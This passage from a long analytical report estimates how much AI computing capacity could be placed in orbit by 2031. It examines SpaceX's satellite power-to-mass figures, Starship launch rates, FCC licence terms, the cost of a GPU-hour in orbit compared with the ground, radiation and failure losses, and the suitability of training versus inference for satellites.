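AI1, the 150-kilowatt satellite design SpaceX showed in June, would weigh 1.5 tons at Musk's figure for specific power. That is slightly less than a Starlink V3 internet satellite, if 60 of those weigh 100 tons. Using Turyshev's figures, AI1 would weigh 5 to 9 tons. One Starship could carry 66 satellites at the lower weight Musk's figure implies, but only 11 to 20 at the weights based on Turyshev's.

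The announced size is consistent with the power. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives 70 to 75 metres. Panels that turn a quarter of the sunlight into electricity produce about 340 watts per square metre, so a 150-kilowatt computer needs about 525 square metres of them, or a strip 70 metres long and 7.5 metres wide. Turyshev's more cautious allowances would widen the strip to about 12 metres, which is still plausible. However, the satellite's weight, which limits the launches, can't be determined from its dimensions.

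Satellites already in orbit are poor guides to the power per ton of future ones. Starcloud-1, which carries a single H100, provides between 6 and 12 kilowatts per ton if the chip can run at its rated power. Very small satellites always do badly on this measure because each needs its own radio, computer and steering.

Starlink is more informative. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) lists about 105 square metres of solar panels for the V2 Mini, the current model. In full sunlight those should produce roughly 29 to 36 kilowatts, and the satellite weighs about 0.6 to 0.8 tons depending on the version. So SpaceX already flies complete satellites with roughly 36 to 60 kilowatts of panel power per ton. Many of the solar arrays in Turyshev's survey produce no more power per ton, even counting only the weight of the array.

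This makes me doubt that the middle column is the right forecast for SpaceX in particular. The V2 Mini's figure suggests that SpaceX builds lighter satellites than the industry norm. It doesn't prove that 60 kilowatts of computing per ton is achievable, because a V2 Mini doesn't carry a rack of GPUs or the radiators to cool one. About 40 kilowatts per ton seems a fair central guess for 2031.

| Specific power | Flights for 100 GW | Flights for 300 GW |
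|---|---|---|
| 100 kW per ton, Musk's figure | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 53 kW per ton, lightest parts | 19,000 | 57,000 |
| 40 kW per ton, central guess for SpaceX | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 17–29 kW per ton, Turyshev | 34,000–59,000 | 102,000–177,000 |

The table assumes 100 tons per flight, no failures, and that Musk's kilowatts refer to IT power. If he meant the output of the solar panels, his 100 gigawatts would run only about 84 gigawatts of computers.

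Factories would have to grow along with the launch sites. Satellites with 300 gigawatts of IT power need about 1,050 square kilometres of panels, while the whole Starlink fleet has at most about one. On the ground, those panels would be rated at about 260 gigawatts, half of what the world now installs in a year, so making enough cells is conceivable. But nobody builds cells into light, folding arrays that survive a launch on anything like this scale.

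### What the FCC approved

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026, six days before Musk's interview, to launch up to a million satellites for its constellation. SatNews (2026) reported that the company had recently launched its 11,000th Starlink satellite. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved the application on 25 November.

The FCC granted part of SpaceX's application and deferred part, according to the order as quoted in EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital* (2026). The deferred part may include the higher orbits. The FCC's questions to SpaceX during the review show that the company had asked for altitudes from 500 to 2,000 kilometres and had given an example layout between 686 and 1,002. In Szondy's account, the approved system goes no higher than 1,002 kilometres. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s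 Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* adds that the order limits the spectrum SpaceX can use and requires safeguards against interference.

Press accounts of the deadlines differ mostly in how much they include. Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026) mentions only that the first satellite is due by 2033. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports the full schedule from order DA 26-1273:

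| Deadline | Satellites in orbit | Capacity at 150 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | 150 kW |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 75 GW |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 150 GW |

SpaceX wanted no deadlines, according to the notice that the FCC (2026) published in February, but this licence gives it 14 years to complete the whole network, compared with nine under its 2018 Starlink licence. SpaceX could miss Musk's prediction by a factor of a million and still comply, so the schedule is almost no help in forecasting 2031.

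The number of satellites is a more useful limit. A million satellites at 150 kilowatts each would provide 150 gigawatts, less than one year of additions at the few hundred gigawatts a year that Musk predicted, and would take years to build up. If each satellite lasts five years, maintaining the full fleet would require only 200,000 new satellites a year, or 30 gigawatts. SpaceX could exceed that rate while filling the constellation, but it couldn't sustain the higher rate without a larger licence or larger satellites. Larger satellites would be the easier option because the limit of a million applies to the number of spacecraft and not their power, although a new design might need fresh approval.

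Crowding could also become a limit. Marcy notes that more than a million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 centimetres across are already in low orbit, and that satellites on polar paths meet equatorial debris at about 10 kilometres per second. A piece a few centimetres wide would do severe damage. Marcy's warnings about structures nearly as large in the sky as the Moon concern single 5-gigawatt stations with arrays 4 kilometres on a side. A Starmind satellite is far smaller, at 70 metres, but a million of them would have about 500 square kilometres of panels, more than 30 times the area of one such station, and each satellite would have to avoid all the others.

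### The other constellations

SpaceX is the only company with both a large plan and a rocket that might carry it out before 2031. The table shows how much power each constellation would have if every satellite matched AI1, which is a generous assumption for most of them. For example, Adaspace's first 12 satellites, part of the Three-Body constellation, each use well under a kilowatt for computing.

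| Operator | Date of plan or filing | Size | Total at 150 kW per satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Starmind | January 2026 | Up to 1,000,000 satellites | 150 GW |
| Starcloud | March 2026 | Up to 88,000 | 13 GW |
| Blue Origin | March 2026 | 51,600 | 8 GW |
| Adaspace, China | First 12 launched in May 2025 | 2,800 | 0.4 GW |
| Google, Suncatcher | November 2025 | 81 in the example cluster | 0.01 GW |

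All the rivals' satellites together would have about 21 gigawatts, a small fraction of what Musk's rate would add in one year. Filings cost little compared with satellites, and Starcloud had launched only one satellite when it filed.

Google's plan is at an earlier stage but has more concrete next steps. Marcy dates the first launches to as early as 2027. In Google's design, satellites carrying TPUs fly within about a kilometre of each other, close enough for very fast laser links, so that a cluster could act as one large computer. In early 2026, China's main state space contractor, CASC, announced a five-year plan for data centres in space. Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy dates only from December 2026, and the estimates below do not rely on it.

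Forecasts from financial analysts need the same unit checks as companies' plans. Jeff Pu, who covers technology suppliers, forecast 5 gigawatts of orbital computing by 2028, but his rack count multiplied by the power per rack gives only 2.8 gigawatts. The larger figure is about 1.8 times the smaller, which is close to the ratio of generating capacity to IT power on the ground, so it may include power that never reaches a chip, or it may simply be a mistake.

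The lower figure is still very hard to reach. It would take almost 19,000 satellites the size of AI1, far more than the number of Starlinks launched by January 2026. They would fill 280 Starships at Musk's figure for specific power, or 700 at 40 kilowatts per ton. SpaceX would have little more than a year to launch them, even if its first satellite flies on schedule.

### Low, middle and high values for 2031

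The number of Starship flights matters most, and the projection starts from the late-2026 pace of about eight a year. Falcon flights grew by about 45% a year, from about 26 in 2020 to 165 in 2025. Starship flights could grow faster, because they start from a lower base and SpaceX designed both stages for reuse. They could also stall, given the program's record of delays.

| Assumption for 2031 | Low | Middle | High |
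|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in Starship flights | 1.5-fold | Twofold | Threefold |
| Starship flights | 61 | 256 | 1,944 |
| Share carrying AI satellites | 25% | 60% | 60% |
| Payload | 100 tons | 100 tons | 150 tons |
| Specific power | 20 kW per ton | 40 kW per ton | 60 kW per ton |
| Share that works | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| Addition during 2031 | 0.02 GW | 0.5 GW | 9 GW |
| Addition in H100e | 90,000 | 2 million | 39 million |
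| Stock at end of 2031 | 0.05 GW | 0.9 GW | 13 GW |

As with the ground estimates, there is roughly a 10% chance that the outcome falls above the range and a 10% chance that it falls below it. The H100e figures assume that computing per watt keeps improving by 30% a year and that satellites carry the newest chips. The stock figures assume that large-scale launches begin in 2028 and grow at the same rate as Starship's flights.

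In the low case, Starship's flight rate grows about as fast as Falcon's did, and most of its flights go to Starlink, the Moon and paying customers. SpaceX launches about 170 AI satellites in the year, as a product for a few customers or as an extended experiment, and more of them fail than it expects. A few dozen large satellites from Blue Origin or China would then make up a noticeable share of the capacity in orbit.

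The middle case has Starship flights doubling every year for five years, which would be remarkable growth compared with any earlier rocket. SpaceX would launch about 15,000 tons of AI satellites in 2031, twice the mass of everything it had put into orbit by March 2026. That is about 3,500 satellites at 175 kilowatts each. SpaceX has built thousands of Starlink satellites, but the AI satellites would be several times heavier.

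The high case assumes that nearly everything goes right. Starship flies more than five times a day, and three of those daily flights carry AI satellites lighter than anything in Turyshev's survey would allow. Tests take about one month instead of three. The 39 million H100e that enter service that year would equal nearly all the AI computing running on Earth at the end of 2026.

With the other assumptions unchanged, the middle case would rise from 0.5 to 1.2 gigawatts if SpaceX achieved Musk's 100 kilowatts per ton, or to 3.7 gigawatts if flights tripled every year instead of doubling. To put 300 gigawatts into orbit in 2031, SpaceX would have to multiply its flights about fivefold every year, from 8 in 2026 to 30,000, even with 100 kilowatts per ton, no failures and every flight carrying AI satellites. If each rocket carried 200 tons, flights would still have to grow about 4.5-fold a year.

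## Whether orbit will be cheap enough to be used

The projection of half a gigawatt for 2031 assumes that 60% of Starship's flights carry AI satellites. That share is a business decision, because SpaceX can also fill its rockets with internet satellites and other companies' cargo. Launch capacity therefore limits how many AI satellites can fly, but how much of that capacity SpaceX uses for them depends partly on cost. If a chip earns less in orbit than on the ground, its owner needs some other reason to launch it.

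### What an hour of computing costs

The cost of computing over the hardware's life has six parts: chips, power supply, launch, the satellite itself, operation, and output lost to failures. Nishball and colleagues estimated them for a 30.5-kilowatt cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 GPUs at 2026 prices. They spread the price of each purchase over the equipment's life, like loan repayments, added running costs, and adjusted for chips that stop working.

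| Cost per GPU for one hour | Ground | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | $1.81 | $2.00 |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $0.36 | None |
| Satellite, including solar panels and radiators | None | $3.04 |
| Launch | None | $3.25 |
| Electricity | $0.18 | None |
| Other operation | $0.03 | $0.36 |
| Lost output | $0.12 | $2.27 |
| Total | $2.49 | $10.91 |

Their published figures combine satellite and launch costs, and the table divides them by purchase cost. The electricity row uses their price of 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each total is off by a cent because of rounding.

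The servers are nearly identical, but they cost more to finance in orbit because investors in a satellite want a return of 15% a year instead of 10.3%. The satellite and its launch cost $3.1 million and the satellite lasts 5 years, whereas the ground facility costs $382,000 and lasts 15. Lost output is high because the operator has to launch 20% more chips than it needs, and radiation interrupts the rest 5% of the time.

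Those losses raise the cost of the chips alone from $2.00 to $2.53 an hour, which is more than the total cost on the ground. On these assumptions, computing in orbit would still cost more even if the satellite, launch and operation were free. Cheaper rockets are necessary, but reliability and financing have to improve too.

### Launch price, lifetime and chip price

A short formula reproduces the orbital total to within two cents:

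cost per hour = [f × (C + S + m × L) / 730 + O] × (1 + s) / a

C is the price of the servers per GPU ($61,300), S is the cost of building the satellite per GPU ($93,000), m is the satellite's mass per GPU (62.5 kilograms), and L is the launch price per kilogram ($1,600). The owner repays a fraction f of the total each month (0.0238 at 15% a year over five years), and a month has 730 hours. O is the hourly cost of operation, s is the share of spare chips, and a is the share of time the chips are available. The mass is inferred from the launch bill of $1.6 million and implies about 30 kilowatts per ton.

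| Change to the 2026 case | Ground | Orbit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.49 | $10.91 | 4.4 |
| Launch costs $250 per kilogram | $2.49 | $7.45 | 3.0 |
| Launch is free | $2.49 | $6.81 | 2.7 |
| Satellite lasts 3 years | $2.49 | $15.71 | 6.3 |
| Satellite lasts 10 years, with new chips after 5 | $2.49 | $8.37 | 3.4 |
| Chips cost half as much | $1.55 | $9.66 | 6.2 |
| Chips cost twice as much | $4.40 | $13.45 | 3.1 |

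Nishball and colleagues say SpaceX envisions a Starship launch price of $250 per kilogram. Further cuts below that price would hardly help, because building the satellite costs far more than launching it. The ten-year case leaves out the cost of launching new chips. Expensive chips lower the ratio of orbital to ground costs, because data centers in both places need them, but they widen the gap in dollars.

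No single change would bring the cost of orbit close to that of the ground, so several have to happen together. If launch falls to $250 per kilogram, satellites cost a fifth as much to build and last ten years, operating costs fall to $0.15 an hour, and investors accept the same return as on the ground, orbit would cost $3.25 an hour, about 30% more than the ground. Nishball and colleagues expect roughly that premium by the early 2030s in their base case. Most of the remaining gap comes from lost output. If orbit lost as little output as the ground does, it would cost $2.70 an hour.

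### Radiation, failed chips and replacement

A single particle of radiation can flip a bit in a chip, turning a 0 into a 1, and years of exposure gradually wear out the circuits. The accumulated dose looks manageable in low orbits. Turyshev gives about 5,000 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) over five years for a dawn-to-dusk orbit at 600 kilometres, behind a few millimetres of aluminium. Google tested one of its TPUs in a proton beam. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) reports that Google's engineers expect 750 rad over five years behind the equivalent of 10 millimetres of aluminium, and that they judged this dose acceptable.

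Much of the difference between those doses probably comes from the shielding, and that much aluminium weighs 27 kilograms per square metre. The dose Turyshev gives also rises with altitude, to between 12,000 and 20,000 rad at 1,200 kilometres, so Musk's idea of flying high enough to escape the Earth's shadow would shorten the life of the chips or require heavier shielding.

Flipped bits cost time. Memory can correct many of them automatically, but others force the computer to return to its last saved state. Turyshev's approximation for the share of time lost is

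loss = c / τ + R × (r + τ / 2)

where c is the time needed to save the state, τ the time between saves, R the rate of errors and r the time to restart. If a satellite spends one minute saving every hour, suffers one such error a day and needs ten minutes to restart, it loses 4.4% of its time, close to the 5% that Nishball and colleagues assume. Large training jobs fare worse. Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won’t Be In Space Anytime Soon* points out that nearly every chip in a data centre works in step during training, so one failure can disrupt them all.

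Permanent failures are harder to estimate. Nishball and colleagues use 3 to 6% of GPUs a year, based on experience on the ground. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, uses a cost model by Andrew McCalip that assumes 9%. In Patel's interview, Musk proposed running new GPUs on the ground first and launching the survivors. Nishball and colleagues estimate that such a trial would cost about $10,500 for all 16 GPUs, 1% of the cost of the servers, so it would be well worth the money if it worked. But nobody has years of failure data from orbit, since the only H100-class GPU known to have flown has been there for 13 months.

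When a chip fails in orbit, the panels and radiators that served it go unused. Forethought estimates that operators would need perhaps 38% more of this hardware over five years, which is about what a 6% annual failure rate would require.

Whole satellites fail as well, through collisions, faulty engines or bad software. If a fraction λ fails each year over a planned life of T years, the cost of each unit of computing rises by

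λT / (1 − e^(−λT))

With a five-year life, losing 10% a year raises the cost by 27%, and losing 20% raises it by 58%. Turyshev adds obsolescence, because a surviving satellite still carries old chips. If chips on the ground improve by about 20% a year, the 27% becomes 93%. The 93% overstates orbit's disadvantage, because chips already installed on the ground become obsolete just as fast. The same formula gives a 58% increase for a ground chip that never fails, so orbit is only about 22% worse on this measure (1.93 ÷ 1.58).

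Orbit's main disadvantage is that replacing the chips means replacing the whole satellite. A data centre can install new chips in an old building, but a satellite's panels and radiators burn up with it. Nishball and colleagues expect that from 2032 robots will extend satellites' lives to ten years, but the Government Accountability Office called servicing in orbit "underdeveloped" in an April 2026 paper.

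### Why the published dates differ

The estimates of when orbit will become competitive run from 2028 to beyond the 2040s, and several of them are conditions rather than dates.

| Source | When orbit becomes competitive | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, February 2026 | August 2028 to February 2029 | Cheap launch, 100 kilowatts per ton, solar power a tenth of its cost on the ground |
| Forethought, May 2026 | 2029 to 2031, if Starship stays on track | Matches off-grid power at $250 per kilogram |
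| Nishball and colleagues, "Elon Musk" case, June 2026 | Near parity by the early 2030s | Ground additions peak in 2028, and Terafab succeeds |
| Nishball and colleagues, base case, June 2026 | Late 2030s or about 2040 | Ground capacity keeps growing, and satellites become much cheaper |
| Turyshev, May 2026 | No date | Launch and construction together cost $250–1,000 per kilogram |
| NSDPI, May 2026 | No date | Launch at $30 per kilogram, cheaper satellites and 1% chip failures |
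| van Berkel, July 2026 | No date, but promising for inference | Launch at $200 per kilogram, 100 kilowatts per ton |

The mid-2030s date that Karen Howard of the Government Accountability Office gave Giella is for large orbital sites, not cost parity. In its own paper, the agency says only that some data-centre satellites are planned by then. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, is more pessimistic, calling it "highly unlikely" that orbital data centres would make economic sense in the next decade or two. He sells computing on the ground, so he has an interest in the answer, as Musk does.

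Much of the disagreement comes from launch cost, which is the satellite's mass multiplied by the launch price per kilogram. Van Berkel uses Musk's 10 kilograms per kilowatt and $200 per kilogram, so launching a gigawatt costs $2 billion, far less than the $35 billion to $60 billion he gives for building a gigawatt on the ground. At Turyshev's 40 kilograms per kilowatt and a present-day price of $1,500 per kilogram, the same launch costs $60 billion. Estimates of today's price also differ. Nishball and colleagues put Falcon 9 at $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram, while Turyshev uses SpaceX's public price of about $3,400.

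The studies also compare different things. Forethought's thresholds of $250 and $50 per kilogram concern the cost of energy, so a satellite could meet them and still lose money on failed chips. Turyshev and McCalip compare only the infrastructure around the chips. In McCalip's model, a gigawatt for five years costs $135.6 billion in orbit and $16.6 billion on the ground. Even with launch at $1 per kilogram, orbit would cost $58.9 billion, because the satellites cost $22 per watt. However, his satellites spend 40% of their time in shadow, and a dawn-to-dusk orbit would reduce the $135.6 billion to roughly $80 billion.

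Musk's date rests mainly on cheap solar power. He told Patel that Chinese cells cost 25 to 30 cents a watt, that they produce five times as much power in space, and that needing no batteries makes space power ten times cheaper. If panels on the ground average 25% of their rated output, those figures imply a saving of about $2 billion per gigawatt. At his figure of 100 kilowatts per ton, the saving would cover launch at $200 per kilogram, with nothing left to build the rest of the satellite. At 40 kilowatts per ton, it would cover launch at only $80 per kilogram.

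The early dates therefore hold only if Starship works and is reused frequently, satellites are light, and the ground industry is in trouble, all at the same time. The base case of Nishball and colleagues is the most useful for 2031 because it includes every part of the cost, though they describe even that case as optimistic. In it, computing in orbit costs more than four times as much as on the ground in 2026 and about 30% more in the early 2030s.

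### Is the shortage worth paying for?

In the interview, Patel told Musk that energy is only 10 to 15% of the cost of a data centre, so free sunlight saves little, while GPUs that nobody can repair wear out sooner. Energy's share may be lower still. Epoch AI estimates that a large American data centre costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year. On its assumptions about price and use, electricity accounts for about $0.6 million of that, or 7%. Figures from Nishball and colleagues give nearly 8%.

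A satellite also replaces the building, transformers and cooling plant, so orbit could save more than the cost of energy. But these items, electricity and staff together make up $0.57 of the $2.37 hourly cost on the ground, excluding lost output. Orbit can therefore save at most about a quarter of that cost, because the rest is for hardware that is needed in orbit too.

Musk replied that the issue is the availability of energy, not its price. This can be a good argument, because a company may pay extra to get computing sooner. Nishball and colleagues calculate that bringing 200 megawatts online six months early is worth $400 to 500 million, or $4 to 5 million per megawatt for each year gained. Gaining two years would therefore be worth $8 to 10 million per megawatt. At 2026 prices, the satellites and launch cost about $89 million per megawatt more than a ground facility, so no plausible delay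 on the ground would justify the extra cost.

The reply gets stronger as orbit gets cheaper. If orbit costs $3.25 an hour, the premium over five years has a present value of about $14 million per megawatt, and a buyer would pay it to get capacity three years sooner. But the buyer can also generate power on site. Nishball and colleagues estimate that this costs up to $170 per megawatt-hour and $20 million per megawatt for the facility, which raises the ground cost to about $2.90 an hour. Orbital capacity would then have to arrive about a year and a half sooner than ground capacity to be worth the difference. Builders finish large sites in under two years, so the satellites would have to be nearly ready when the buyer ordered them.

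Even if no more power were available on the ground at any price, a satellite's revenue would still have to cover its cost. Large AI contracts bring in $12 to 13 million per megawatt a year, or about $2.60 to $2.80 per GPU-hour. Rents would have to quadruple to cover the 2026 cost of orbit. To cover a cost of $3.25 per GPU-hour, they would have to rise by 15 to 25%, which is plausible given that they rose about 30% in early 2026. An owner with unused chips would launch them sooner, because the chips are already paid for. A power shortage could therefore bring large-scale deployment forward by some years, but only after satellites had become much cheaper than they are now.

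### Reasons to launch before parity

One reason to put data centres in orbit is to avoid waiting for permits and grid connections on the ground. The US regulator took ten months to license up to a million satellites, whereas Nishball and colleagues put the wait for a grid connection in northern Virginia at about seven years. This comparison makes orbit look faster than it is, because the satellites must still be built and launched, and the Government Accountability Office asks whether the country has enough launch sites. Still, a company that expects local opposition to its next ten data centres might pay more for orbit to avoid it.

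Armed forces have other reasons to put computers in orbit. NSDPI argues that computers spread across many satellites are hard to destroy in one strike, and that splitting sensitive data among them limits what a thief can learn from any one satellite. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Data Centers in Space Could Enable Golden Dome* reports that US officials see uses in missile defence, where satellites could find and track targets with less help from the ground. This work can be worth a high price because the data originate in space. Weiss, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Tech to Space*, a study done to support the European Space Agency, see the same advantage for civilian imaging. These jobs need far less computing than a public chatbot, so they could support megawatts of computing in orbit but probably not gigawatts.

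National programmes could add to that, because a government that wants its own orbital computers will not wait until they are cheaper than data centres on Earth. NSDPI describes China's Three-Body constellation as part of a military and intelligence strategy, and the European Union and Japan have their own projects.

SpaceX has the strongest reason to start early, because it can launch at cost instead of paying the price charged to customers. McCalip calls this kind of integration "the whole ballgame". The company also gains experience and a use for Starship, and Giella cites a report predicting that firms will absorb some losses for such benefits. According to Nishball and colleagues, Musk could receive up to 302 million shares if data centres beyond Earth reach 100 terawatts a year, but that target is a thousand times the company's own goal of 100 gigawatts, which weakens the incentive.

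Cost limits what any of these motives can achieve. At 2026 prices, a gigawatt in orbit costs about $133 billion including chips, so the $85.7 billion that SpaceX raised when it went public would buy less than two-thirds of one. In the $3.25 case, a gigawatt would cost about $50 billion. At that price, the middle projection of half a gigawatt in 2031 would cost $25 billion, which a determined company could spend on a business that is not yet profitable. The high projection of 9 gigawatts would cost $450 billion and would need customers willing to pay for most of it. Musk's few hundred gigawatts would cost about $15 trillion a year.

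## How training and inference change the forecast

The cost comparison used the same price for an hour of chip time for every workload. That is reasonable for inference, which one satellite can do alone. A large training run needs thousands of racks to exchange data continually, and satellites do this far more slowly than racks in a building. A gigawatt in orbit could therefore be worth nearly as much as a gigawatt on the ground for inference, but only a few per cent as much for training.

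### What each workload needs

A large language model can have trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one common way of training on many racks, each rack holds a copy of the model, processes part of a batch of tokens and calculates how every parameter should change. The racks then average their results over the network, and each must wait for the average before starting the next step.

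Copies of a finished model don't need to exchange data to serve users, because one user's request doesn't depend on another's. Each copy needs a tightly linked group of chips with enough fast memory to hold the model's parameters and the conversations in progress. The chips reread much of that memory for every new token, so reading memory usually limits their speed more than arithmetic does.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, combines training and inference. Musk was referring to it when he told Patel that inference already makes up most of training.

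Whether he was right depends on how one measures it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six, so generation is only a quarter of the arithmetic if the model learns once from every token. But chips generate text much less efficiently than they train. The share of chip time that goes to generation is

share = (2 / g) / (2 / g + 6k / t)

where g is the utilisation during generation, t the utilisation during training steps, and k the fraction of generated tokens that the model learns from. van Berkel gives 40 to 70% for t in large training runs. If t is 40%, g is 10% and the model learns from every token, generation takes 57% of the time. If developers discard half the tokens, it takes 73%.

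So Musk's statement is plausible for reinforcement learning, measured in chip time. For it to hold for all training, even if generation takes 73% of reinforcement learning time, reinforcement learning would have to take more than two-thirds of training time. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much computing as the earlier stage of training, which would put generation at roughly 36% of the total. Reinforcement learning's share has probably grown since then, but no leading developer has published the figures needed to check whether the statement holds for all training.

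The distinction matters for orbit because satellites could generate the attempts while a data centre on the ground did the learning. Each satellite would then need the updated model from time to time. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up a terabyte, which a link of 100 gigabits per second can send in 80 seconds. Sending a new version every hour would use about 2% of the link's time.

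### How computing divides today

In company accounts, "inference" means running models for customers, which is narrower than Musk's use of the word. Generating text during a model's own training counts as research and training.

| Company and period | Research and training | Inference | What counts as inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion (69%) | $1.8 billion (31%) | Serving customers on computing that OpenAI pays for |
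| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) | Serving customers, including through other companies' clouds |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $1.0–3.3 billion (17–59%) | $2.3–4.6 billion (41–83%) | Cost of serving customers at an assumed gross margin of 60–80% |

Epoch AI compiled the OpenAI figures from press reports. They leave out the computers Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which Epoch AI thinks could increase OpenAI's computing by as much as 25%. Adding 25% to the 2024 figures would raise the share for inference from 31% to about 45%. For Anthropic, Epoch AI took the training cost from press reports and estimated the inference cost from the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers.

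The 2026 row is a rough calculation. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter and had revenue of $11.6 billion. At a gross margin of 40%, inference for customers would have cost $7 billion, more than the company's entire computing bill, so the margin must have been higher. At 70%, inference would have been 62% of the bill. Inference was therefore probably more than half of Anthropic's computing spending by mid-2026, up from 40% in 2025.

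Spending is an imperfect guide to computing capacity, though, because a company can pay more for the same chips. Sacra reports that the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its computing and infrastructure costs fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, mainly because the company bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

Epoch AI found that the final training runs of released models used a minority of the research and training computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The share was about 12% at MiniMax, excluding its video models, and similar at OpenAI. The rest includes experiments, some small enough to run on one satellite. Slow links between satellites would therefore rule out less research and training than if all of it consisted of large runs.

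The worldwide split between training and inference is mostly guesswork. Assuming chips take one quarter to enter service, the five largest American developers used about 38% of the capacity operating at the end of 2025. If they spent 40% of their capacity on inference and everyone else spent 50 to 90%, inference would account for 46 to 71% of capacity worldwide.

Forecasts of the split between training and inference are even scarcer. Van Berkel reproduces a projection by the consultancy McKinsey in which investment in training grows 22% a year to 2030. If training and research use 42% of the 39 gigawatts expected on the ground at the end of 2026, and their power use grows at that rate, they would need 36 gigawatts at the end of 2030. That would leave 83% of the middle projection of 220 gigawatts for inference. This share is probably too high, because it assumes training grows at McKinsey's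 rate while total capacity grows much faster. The power needed by the largest training runs has also been growing about 2.2-fold a year. Van Berkel reconciles this with the slower growth in investment by suggesting that developers will do fewer, larger runs. A range of 60 to 85% for inference seems reasonable for 2030 and 2031.

### Can one satellite serve a large model?

A rack of 72 GB300s has 288 gigabytes of fast memory per GPU, or 20.7 terabytes in all. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at 8 bits, leaving 19.7 terabytes for conversations. A 100,000-token conversation that needs 100 kilobytes per token takes up 10 gigabytes, so the rack can hold about 1,970 at once. A model ten times as large would also fit, with room for about 1,000 such conversations. The leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models, but one rack could probably hold most of them.

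The rack is also fast enough. Each GB300 reads 8 terabytes per second from its memory, so the rack can read everything it holds in about 36 milliseconds. If it does this once for each new token, each of the 1,970 users can receive up to 28 tokens per second, or about 55,000 in total. At 4 bytes per token, that is less than 2 megabits per second, about the data rate of a video call. The satellite SpaceX plans to fly first could power only about three-quarters of a full Vera Rubin rack, which would slow the output without reducing the memory.

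Van Berkel is a little more cautious. He estimates that a trillion-parameter service with eight copies of the model needs a handful of racks today, and says that fitting the work onto single satellites is a reasonable near-term goal. He and Forethought both conclude that inference suits orbit.

Delay is a small problem for most users. A signal takes a few milliseconds to reach the ground from low orbit. The satellite that holds a conversation in memory will soon move out of the user's view, so other satellites have to relay the messages. In the worst case, the satellite is on the far side of the Earth and a message takes about 75 milliseconds each way. An AI agent that called software on the ground 200 times during a task would then lose 30 seconds, which matters little if the task takes an hour. The delay would matter more for a voice assistant.

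The comparison can favour orbit when the data come from space. In *When to compute in space*, Thummala and Falco (2025) exclude any location that misses a fixed requirement, then score the rest by delay, reliability, cost and other measures. In their example, a spacecraft has to detect intrusions into its own systems within 250 milliseconds. They assume 180 milliseconds for an orbital data centre and 320 for one on the ground, so only the orbital one is fast enough. These figures are illustrative, and the same test would usually favour the ground for a user in Chicago.

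### Training across satellites

The speeds below are for one direction.

| Connection | Gigabytes per second | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU to others in a GB300 rack | 900 | Under 1 microsecond |
| One rack to the rest of a data centre | 7,200 | About 1 microsecond per link |
| Satellite to satellite, Starlink laser | 12.5 | Milliseconds over long distances |
| Satellite to satellite, Google's laboratory test | 100 | Not yet flown |
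| Satellite to satellite, Suncatcher proposal | Up to 1,250 | About 20 microseconds per link, by van Berkel's assumption |
| Satellite to ground, Starlink V3 design | 125 down, 20 up | A few milliseconds |

Google's test for Suncatcher used one pair of optical transceivers on a laboratory bench and sent 800 gigabits per second each way. Reaching the proposed 10 terabits per second would take about a dozen such channels side by side. The satellites must also fly close together, because the power a laser delivers to a distant receiver falls with the square of the distance. Starcloud-1 ran a language model and trained a small one on Shakespeare, but it did both on a single GPU and so did not test a link between satellites.

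Van Berkel's study, published in July 2026, compares a data centre of 8,000 racks with a network of 8,000 satellites. Each system has about a gigawatt of power in total. He models the satellites in either a flat grid or a cube, each linked to its nearest neighbours. He compares the networks by bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machines can send data to the other half. The data centre's is 28,800 terabytes per second. With Starlink's present lasers, the satellites' would be 10 terabytes per second in the cube and 2.25 in the flat grid.

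A model with a trillion parameters exchanges about 12 terabytes per training step, or 12 bytes per parameter. Based on his figures, this exchange takes 1.2 seconds in the cube and 0.4 milliseconds on the ground. With a batch of a million tokens, the calculation takes 3 milliseconds at half the machines' peak speed. Training in the cube would therefore be about 400 times slower, since the chips would be idle almost all the time. He roughly estimates that training would cost more than 100 times as much.

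That conclusion depends heavily on the batch size. A batch of a million tokens gives each of the 576,000 GPUs fewer than two tokens, which is implausible for so large a machine. Meta used batches of up to 16 million tokens for its largest Llama 3 model. With a larger batch, the chips do more calculation for each exchange of data, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting. The table shows both cases for the cube, assuming that the satellites can calculate and exchange data at the same time.

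| Link between satellites | Exchange per step | Slowdown, 1 million tokens | Slowdown, 16 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second, Starlink laser | 1,200 ms | 400 times | 25 times |
| 800 gigabits per second, laboratory test | 150 ms | 50 times | 3 times |
| 10 terabits per second, Suncatcher proposal | 12 ms | 4 times | None |

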